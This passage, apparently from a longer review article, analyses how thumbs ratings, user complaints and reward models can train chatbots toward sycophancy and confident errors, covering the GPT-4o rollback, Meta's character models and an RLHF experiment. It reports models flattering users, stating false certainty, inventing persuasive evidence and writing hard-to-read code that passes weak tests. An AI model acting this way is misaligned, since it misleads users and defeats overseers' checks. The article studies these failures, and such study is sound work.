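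But some of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified these conversations. A conversation counted as containing distorted actions only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the AI's influence. Someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The conversations with false beliefs contained statements such as "this makes so much sense" and "thank you for saving the day Claude". Users who say such things are probably more satisfied than average, whether or not their new belief is true. The comparison shows that ratings depend on what users notice, but it cannot show that false answers get better ratings than true ones would have.

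Timing could also explain part of the high ratings. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, and the positivity rate for all conversations was higher in the later months. Pooling the months could therefore make these conversations look better rated than the baseline even if users rated them no differently from others in the same month. Since no month had a positivity rate above 83.7%, this effect could add at most about 4 points. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic but did not report a comparison within months.

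They acknowledge further limits in their analysis. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have clicked thumbs-up for a helpful paragraph unrelated to the false belief. The people who rate are self-selected. And nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply to the same message, because the logs contain only one reply to each message. Researchers could find out with an experiment that randomly gives users one of two replies.

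### Flattery, false precision and ordinary factual errors

It is also unclear how much of this evidence concerns confident errors rather than sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues separately examined 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from December 2025, most of them unrated. In conversations with at least moderate potential for false beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation. Users brought a suspicion or a grand claim about themselves, Claude confirmed it with words like "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain", and the users built on the reply. Users might give such answers a thumbs-up because they sound certain or because they say what the users hope to hear.

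The next most common cause was false precision, in which Claude gave specific answers about things nobody could know, such as what another person was thinking. This is closer to a confident error, because Claude claimed to know more than it could. Outright fabrication was less common. The researchers did not report separate positivity rates for these causes, so their ratings data cannot show whether users reward unjustified certainty without flattery.

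Ordinary factual mistakes are mostly missing from the analysis. Before the detailed classification, a smaller model screened out conversations that had no apparent bearing on disempowerment. Its instructions were to exclude topics such as coding, definitions, explanations and how-to questions, unless something else in the conversation raised concern. It would probably have excluded a conversation in which a user asked when the Suez Canal opened, got the wrong year and moved on.

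Clear cases of users adopting false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, or about one in 2,000. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since most people who act on a false belief have no reason to return and tell Claude. In the rated conversations, the share reached about 1% in August 2025 and then fell somewhat. Even if all these users clicked thumbs-up, the average rating would barely change. Their ratings would matter more if a developer trained a model on ratings from the personal topics where these conversations are concentrated.

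### A test of Anthropic's preference model

A company can collect skewed clicks without skewing its models. OpenAI has trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but a developer can also ignore the clicks or combine them with other signals. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, favoured disempowering answers. The model was about as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

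The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply. The user might ask Claude to confirm a dubious belief or make a decision for them. They kept the 360 prompts that most often drew disempowering replies from a model instructed to give them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and another model judged which ones were disempowering. The researchers used *best-of-N sampling*, taking N answers and keeping the one that the preference model scored highest. Raising N imitates stronger training pressure without training a model. If the preference model tended to score disempowering answers higher, they would become more common among the selected answers as N rose.

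Disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common. The researchers also simulated one preference model that always chose a disempowering answer when one was available and another that always avoided them. The real model's results fell between these extremes, near the rate at which Claude already gave such answers. Users appeared to favor disempowering conversations, but the preference model neither reproduced that preference nor counteracted it.

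In one example, a tired user with a report due asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop and eat immediately, then work for exactly 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the commanding answer 0.84 and the more tentative one −0.14. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means people would choose the commanding answer about 73% of the time.

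Neither answer contains a factual error for the user to miss, so something else must explain the higher score, such as a preference for clear directions. The higher score is also easy to defend because the tired user had asked for a decision. Separating unwelcome hedging from useful caution is hard in this example, and it was also difficult for the researchers' automated judge. They found that it sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason, and sometimes put identical advice in different categories only because one version included a phrase like "but you know best".

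The prompts were also artificial and chosen to bring out bad behaviour, so the test cannot show how often the preference model would favour a misleading answer in ordinary use. The test does not trace any of the model's preferences to thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks.

### Complaints and praise in users' own words

Users also give feedback in their next message, such as "That's wrong, it doesn't compile", even if they never press a rating button. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of the Google programmers' messages. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, so this method picked up a reaction about 13 times as often as the thumbs buttons did.

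*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no clear opinion.

Complaints thus greatly outnumber praise in written messages, while four in five thumbs ratings on Claude are positive. The services and users differ, but so do people's reasons for using each channel. A complaint can get the user a better answer, whereas thanking the chatbot or clicking a button usually gets them nothing. Developers should therefore not expect the two channels to show the same level of user satisfaction.

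The amount of written feedback depends heavily on what researchers count as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined 109 conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. It found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, nearly all of it negative. But it counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback, even if the user never said anything was wrong. Peng and colleagues required clearer evidence before calling a message negative, which helps explain their much lower figure.

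A request for more detail may mean that the first answer was poor, or only that the user has become curious. Praise can also be misleading, since Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for complying with an inappropriate request. In the LMSYS conversations, some users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules praised it to encourage more harmful answers.

### Whether models can learn from complaints

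Liu and colleagues then tested written feedback as training data by using the KTO method to train models on answers that had drawn praise or complaints. One small model, Vicuna 7B, scored about the same as before on an easier test and worse on a harder one. Another, Mistral 7B, improved in most comparisons.

The researchers also used the content of the complaints. They gave a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, the original answer and the user's complaint, had it write a better answer, and trained the small models on the results. Vicuna scored 6.86 on the easier test when trained on answers written using WildChat complaints, compared with 6.38 when GPT-4o mini had answered the same questions from scratch, without the complaints. On the harder test, using the complaints lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess users' unspoken wishes may make a model worse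 at following detailed instructions.

An AI judge scored both tests, and Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such judges underestimate the value of feedback. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and inserted an error into each in one of four ways, such as swapping one name for another or deleting a detail that the answer needed to be safe. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's comment about the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations.

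The table gives the results in percent. The last column covers only cases in which the model fixed the problem only when it had the comment. It shows how often an AI judge preferred the version that fixed the problem to the one that didn't. Ties count as failures.

| | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3 | 95.6 | 54.6 |
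| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70 | 89 | 34 |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26 | 53 | 54 |

Comments helped in every case, but the judge often failed to recognise the improvement. In a further test, the larger model judged the smaller model's answers. It picked the fixed version 87.7% of the time for errors that it could fix without help, and 72.2% for errors that it could fix only with a comment. Users' complaints therefore seem most informative about the mistakes that models are worst at spotting themselves.

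The results for inserted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. Another model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and the researchers compared a sample of its decisions with human judgments. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.81 for inserted errors and 0.24 for real complaints. The 34% in the table may therefore partly reflect mistakes about which version was better. The simulated comments were also always correct, whereas real users sometimes complain about answers that are right.

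If the main finding holds, a developer who replaces user feedback with AI judges would lose information about errors that users notice but models fail to detect. AI judges could still help with errors that users miss, such as a date that the judge can identify as wrong.

### A reward model trained on follow-up messages

Peng and colleagues used written feedback on a larger scale. They turned WildChat conversations into 186,000 examples and trained reward models on them. Each example has an answer and a label from 1 (the user clearly rejected the answer) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied).

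On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick a correct answer over one with a more appealing style, the larger of Peng and colleagues' two models was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues believe that users' complaints about long but wrong answers trained the model to give less weight to style. But they built it on a newer language model than many of the conventional models used, which may also have helped, and it did worse than most of them on RewardBench. They did not test whether it penalised hedging.

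Their experiments also show that a few mistaken complaints can make a reward model much worse at judging refusals. Users often objected when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, so the researchers had another model find these cases and correct the labels. It changed 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction and with everything else the same, the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

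A small number of ratings can therefore have a large effect if they are all wrong in the same direction on the same kind of question. Approval of confident errors might have a similar effect in areas where users seldom check, though it would be harder to correct. A model can detect a dangerous request and identify a complaint about the refusal as unjustified, but finding a wrong date that a user accepted requires the correct date.

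### Errors that users do not mention

Users can only complain about errors they notice. They readily notice code that doesn't run, an ignored instruction, an answer in the wrong language or a claim that contradicts something they know. They are much less likely to notice a plausible but wrong date, an invented detail about an unfamiliar subject or a missing warning. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, since a programmer may be happy with a subtly wrong answer.

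If every user in the first worked example who found an error complained, the developer would receive 112 complaints instead of 11 thumbs-downs. Complaints would still not be missing at random, because 80 of the 112 would concern hedged answers and only 32 would concern confident ones.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 WildChat interactions and estimated that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those where something had gone wrong. They sorted these failures into eight types, including the "Confidence Trap", which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines as cases where the AI gives incorrect information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it without challenge.

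Some users who do not complain have still noticed the mistake, and they either correct it themselves and carry on or give up and leave. The 79% also covers many kinds of failure besides factual errors, such as answers that drift away from the question. It is therefore not an estimate of how often users miss confident errors, though it shows that the absence of a complaint is poor evidence of a good answer.

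The WildChat conversations that Potts and Sudhof analysed date from around 2024. To see whether newer systems differ, they replaced the chatbots' replies with replies from three leading 2026 models. Failures became much less common, but users still didn't visibly react to most of those that remained. This test has a weakness, because the users wrote their later messages in response to the old replies.

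If a user doesn't notice an error, the system can even record the wrong answer as a good one. Because explicit praise is so rare, Peng and colleagues treated some follow-up questions as a sign that the user was satisfied. They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral responses as positive because the user had praised a nearby answer on a similar subject. Suppose a user is wrongly told that the Suez Canal opened in 1871 and then asks how long it took to build. A system using these methods could take the question as a sign of satisfaction and record the wrong date as a good answer, even though the user never rated it.

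## Company reports of training on user ratings

After a 2025 update led ChatGPT to flatter users, OpenAI explained how it had used their ratings both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. In 2026, Meta published a detailed account of training the chatbots in its messaging apps. Neither company released the underlying data or measured how often users checked answers, so their accounts mainly cover how ratings affect the next model. The faults they describe are mostly flattery and chattiness, not factual errors.

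### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI updated it every few months. Engineers separately tested many small changes to its training, then combined the promising ones into a single model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update that combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI scores answers on several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and their relative weights shape what the model learns. The company believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

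An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points above. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer trails by 0.25 points overall. With equal weights, it leads by 0.25 points, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which compared the behaviour of a small number of users given the new model with that of other users. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results. It launched the model because users in the A/B tests liked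 it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints followed almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and heard that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

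Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy.

It is also uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that OpenAI's teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. In its longer account, OpenAI was more cautious, saying that any of the changes may have contributed and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI has not published the obvious test, training the same model without the thumbs signal.

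The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, also seems to have flattered users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If the March version had not learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, something else must have made it flatter users. But OpenAI's first statement described such clicks as an ordinary part of its training, so the March version may have learned from them too.

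### One signal for training and for launch

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to help train the April model and as one of the measures in its A/B tests, alongside side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A launch test is most useful when it measures something that training did not already reward, but these tests measured user approval, which the model had already been trained to win.

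The A/B test was still worth running, because it used new clicks from people who had tried the new model. If training had merely exploited quirks in the old data, the new users would probably have liked the model less, and the test could have revealed the problem. The test doesn't protect against users' misjudgments of answers, because new users tend to misjudge them in the same way. A developer who trained on the clicks in the first worked example would push the model towards the confident style, and an A/B test on the same measure would then show an improvement of up to 12 points, with no gain in accuracy.

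Other measures of user behaviour, such as whether people return, add less independent evidence than they seem to, because someone who has accepted a wrong date for the Suez Canal has no reason to click thumbs-down, prefer another answer or leave. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test preferred the April model's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that a thumbs-up share 10 percentage points higher in new users' first-day feedback went with 5% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The same difference in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds.

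Han and colleagues also suggested using their heart-predicting model to screen releases before any A/B test. They used it to score the answers of ten earlier models to 10,000 fixed prompts. Each model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts it received from real users. They recommended combining this screen with checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would mostly measure a positive tone. However, the ten models had not been trained to attract hearts. Once a developer trains on the predictions, a high score may mean only that the new model has learned what raises the predicted score.

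The public noticed the flattery within days because excessive praise is easy to recognise, for example when ChatGPT praises a bad business idea. If a model instead stated more wrong dates with confidence, users would notice and complain much less, so the quick rollback is weak evidence that OpenAI would have detected such a change from users' reactions.

### Changes at OpenAI since the rollback

At the time of the April update, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (invented or false statements) mainly to track progress, not to block launches. A model that made more confident errors could therefore have reached users in much the same way as the flattering April model. After the rollback, the company committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give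 more weight to testers' impressions and add an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback early.

OpenAI has said less about what it changed in training. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It did not say whether it had given thumbs clicks less weight, filtered them or stopped using them as a reward. It still counted whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

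OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released three days later, reports that the company changed its training to penalise sycophancy directly, by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

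That penalty doesn't apply to a wrong date unrelated to the user's opinions. OpenAI measured factual errors separately, using a language model with web search to check claims in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic. The share of claims containing errors was 26% lower for GPT-5's standard model than for GPT-4o. To validate the method, OpenAI had people assess the same claims, and they agreed with the automated checker 75% of the time. When researchers inspected the disagreements, they found that the checker tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Since people asked to judge correctness missed some errors, a casual thumbs-up is even weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

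OpenAI also kept using user preferences in GPT-5, to train the router that sends each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router continued to learn from how often users preferred an answer, when they switched models, and measured correctness. If users like a quick wrong answer as much as a carefully researched one, their preferences won't train the router to choose the slower model. The correctness measure could, depending on its weight, which OpenAI did not give.

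Staff can also change a model in response to feedback. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a company announcement that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. The change added phrases such as "Good question", and OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) notes that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

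More recent work at OpenAI investigates both reward models and user reactions. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, acknowledge that reward models trained on large, noisy collections of human judgments can pick up unintended biases, including sycophancy. They convert a reward model into a readable written rubric, which might also reveal a preference for answers that sound certain. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, has reasoning models study how users respond in order to find and diagnose failures. Investigating a complaint is safer than using it as a reward, because someone can establish what went wrong before the model learns from it. But because the method starts from users' responses, errors that nobody reacts to are hard to find.

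### Predicting what users will do next

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement, and measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them when they did (depth). Much of the conversation is role-play or companionship, where a false statement may be part of the story.

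The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between replies. The team also trained *user signal models*, which predict what a user will do after a reply. They tried five signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. For most signals, the model outputs a number u for each reply, and the label s is 1 if the user took the action and 0 otherwise. Training makes this loss small:

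−[s × log σ(u) + (1 − s) × log(1 − σ(u))]

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, and σ(u) estimates the chance that the user takes the action. The loss is large when σ(u) is close to 1 but the user doesn't take the action, or close to 0 but the user does.

The labels record behaviour but not the reason for it. For the thumbs-up model, a 0 can mean the user disliked the reply, didn't care or never uses the button. For the continued-conversation model, a 1 can mean the user was delighted, wrote back to complain, or believed a wrong answer and asked a follow-up question.

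In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed well with the preference model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still decided not to use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because of a failed version of the chatbot and four biases in the predictions.

### The failure of version 12

For each new version, the team measured a win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. It calculated this rate separately for prompts from ordinary users and from internal testers. It then ran a week-long A/B test against the model in use. The table gives the results in percent, beginning with the version before the failure.

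| | V11 | V12 | V13 | V14 | V15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, user prompts | 66.5 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 68.1 | 55.7 |
| Win rate, internal prompts | 63.7 | 43.7 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 50.3 |
| Change in engagement breadth | +4.5 | +0.1 | +2.1 | +8.8 | +0.4 |
| Change in engagement depth | +18.2 | −2.9 | +19.4 | +11.2 | +5.0 |

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate on user prompts of any version, but real users did not engage with it more widely, and they engaged slightly less deeply. The drop in depth has a margin of error of 2.7 points and is barely distinguishable from no change. Still, the reward model had predicted a clear improvement. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably.

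They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. Their results only weakly support this limit, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful. The gap between the two win rates looks more informative. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 points for version 14 and less than 6 for the other three. However, any threshold is a guess, because there is only one failure to learn from.

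Version 12 failed in nearly the opposite way to the April GPT-4o update. Its reward model's predictions of what users would do were wrong, and the A/B test revealed the error. In OpenAI's A/B test, users did like the new model, but that was a poor guide to whether it was good. Version 12 mainly shows how far a reward model's score can drift from users' actual behaviour under strong training. It is not direct evidence of bias in thumbs data, because the win rates came from models trained on annotators' preferences.

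### Four biases in click predictions

*Delayed feedback* is the problem most closely related to confident errors. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did react to the concrete answer that followed. The thumbs-up model therefore scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. If someone asks when "the canal" opened, for example, they could mean Suez or Panama. It would be better to ask which one, but a model trained on the predictions would learn to pick a canal and answer at length. Training would then discourage clarifying questions, which are a useful way of expressing uncertainty, even if every user checked every date.

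Nie and colleagues also found an *ending bias*. People tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictions rewarded flattery. The team compares this with ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Han and colleagues had seen something similar with hearts at Meta. Their heart-trained models said goodbye more often and ended about half as many replies with a question such as "How can I help you further?"

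The third bias came from *uneven ratios* of positive to negative labels across uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict clicks fairly well just by recognising the use, without learning how good the reply is. If people rated history answers more favourably than medical ones, a mediocre history answer could score higher than an excellent medical one.

The last problem was *confounding by earlier turns*. The models' predicted scores depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest reply. If the user had received three good answers and sent a grateful message, a reply that gave the wrong date for a canal would get a high predicted score because the user had already seemed happy.

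These four biases come from when people click, what they use the chatbot for and how the conversation has gone so far, so they can arise even when users notice every error. More checking by users would therefore leave much of the bias in place. Nie and colleagues describe the biases from their own observations and do not report how large each one was.

### Ranking candidates instead of rewarding them

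The team kept the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up for a more limited purpose, *rejection sampling*. For each prompt from real traffic, an existing model writes several replies. The system scores them with the preference model, uses these predictions as additional scores, and keeps the best reply if it passes a minimum score. Engineers then train the next version to imitate the kept replies.

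The system compares replies to the same prompt, which reduces two of the biases. The use and the earlier conversation are the same for every candidate reply, so a bonus that depends only on them cannot change the ranking. A preference for flattery or against clarifying questions can still change it, because some replies flatter or ask questions more than others.

Selection also limits how far a single round can move the model. If the system picks the best of four replies, a reply's chance of being chosen is at most four times its chance of being written, however high it scores. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, and with a weak drift penalty it can turn a slight preference in the ratings into a near-certain choice. It also keeps generating new replies in response to the scores, so the model has many chances to produce replies that a flawed predictor overrates.

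The protection weakens if a developer repeats the process. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four answers at each step, but over roughly 10,000 training steps, and the model they trained most heavily on hearts still learned to say goodbye for no reason. Meta repeated the selection for every version of its character models, so a small bias could build up there too. Meta's team therefore tracks features such as length, formatting and emoji use in the training data and in the model's replies. It does not list expressed confidence among these features.

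Removing a feature from the reward does not always stop it from becoming more common. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the rise to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations, and it now cleans up those messages too. A developer who stopped a reward model from favouring confident-sounding answers might likewise have to check the training conversations for earlier chatbot replies that sound more certain than they should.

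## Training experiments with flawed feedback

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so its account can't show how much of ChatGPT's flattery came from the thumbs data. An experimenter can instead train a model on feedback with a known flaw, keep everything else fixed, and measure what the model learns. In the best-known experiment of this kind, training made wrong answers more convincing to human judges but didn't make more answers correct. Three critics later found faults in the training code that weaken this result considerably.

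### Training on imperfect judgments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary RLHF produces wrong answers that the people judging them accept as right. They measured whether an answer was correct, whether a person with limited time judged it correct, and what score it earned in training. If the training score has the same flaws as human judgment, the score and human approval can both rise while correctness stays the same.

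The experiments used two tasks. The first, QuALITY, is a set of questions about long passages, about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The researchers cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second, APPS, is a set of programming puzzles. The model wrote a Python program for each puzzle, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, 34 on average.

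The researchers trained models with three reward signals:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and pick the better answer.
- For programming, a short script gave a reward if the program passed the puzzle's two easiest tests.

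The script stood in for human judges because no large collection of human verdicts on such programs existed. In a pilot study, people had judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The script's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts did with each other (0.63). Whether a program was actually correct correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

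The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers in the reading task. For the programming task, they hired ten engineering and computer science students. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Pay depended on accuracy. In the reading task, a correct judgment earned $3 and an incorrect one earned $1.50. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

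The table compares judgments before and after RLHF, in percent except for the first row.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False positive rate | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4.

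Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. This left roughly 100 questions per setting, so each increase has a margin of error of about 13 points. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the increase either. But the evaluators were poor judges even before the model was trained, when they were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

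### Errors that survived checking

The evaluators spent at least as long checking after the model was trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The evaluators approved more errors because their checks found fewer of them.

In the probability model, this lowers d, the chance that a check finds the error, rather than c, the chance that anyone checks. If we assume that every programming evaluator checked, d fell from about 70% to 52%. In the paired worked example, when d is about 70%, a wrong answer wins fewer than half of its comparisons if more than 41% of raters check. When d is 52%, more than 55% would have to check. So if training makes errors harder to find, a developer needs more checking to keep the ratings as accurate as before.

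The researchers read the answers to find out what training had changed. On the reading questions, the model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model produced a passage full of economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Errors of cause and effect became subtler after training.

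The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer named helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. For one puzzle, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests, and its logic was clear enough for a reader to find the mistake. The trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The model had never seen the evaluators' tests, but its training reward was based on similarly easy ones.

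Wen and colleagues did not vary or measure expressed confidence. The changes they describe are mostly in content, such as better-looking evidence and code that passes simple tests. Their experiment is therefore about persuasive errors in general, and a confident tone may have contributed little.

As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness, rewarding only right options and programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. The models' arguments were often unconvincing, because the reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators frequently said they were unsure. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the persuasive errors, and the flaws in the original rewards seem to matter. But the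 control only compares those rewards with a perfect one, so it cannot show how large a flaw is needed to produce such errors.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

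### Stories the models never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment but became suspicious when they reran it, because their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The letter was A in some runs and B in others. When they read the code, they found two problems with the reading task.

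The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument from the model in training, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question.

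On most questions, the model could only guess, and the reward model could not distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. Only more convincing arguments reliably raised the reward. In the original experiment with the general reward model, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is what guessing would produce.

This setup is close to the worst case in the probability model. A reward model without the story resembles a rater who never opens the source, and a model answering without the story is answering questions beyond its knowledge. According to the worked example, training should make confident errors more common on such questions. The reading results may represent that case fairly, but they provide little evidence about questions a model can answer.

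Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes:

- They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training.
- They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts.
- They changed the prompts, so that the model reasoned before choosing an option and the reward model received more detailed instructions for judging arguments.

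With these changes, training on the same kind of human preferences raised accuracy from 49% to about 72%. The reward rose along with accuracy, and the reward hacking disappeared.

To find out which change mattered, they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change and keeps the rest. They went back to the missing and shortened stories but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full stories to learn to answer. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model, the new prompts or both must have stopped the fall. They did not test these two separately.

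The ablation is weaker evidence against persuasive errors than it first appears. Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking only if the reward rose and accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues also worried about the reward rising while accuracy stays the same, which could happen if a model that is still guessing becomes more persuasive. Only human judges could show whether this happened. The new prompts also described a check that marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. This check makes invented evidence less useful, which could explain part of the improvement.

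### The reply and what survives

Chandna and colleagues reran only the training on the reading task with the general reward model. They did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming training. One run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had an academic budget.

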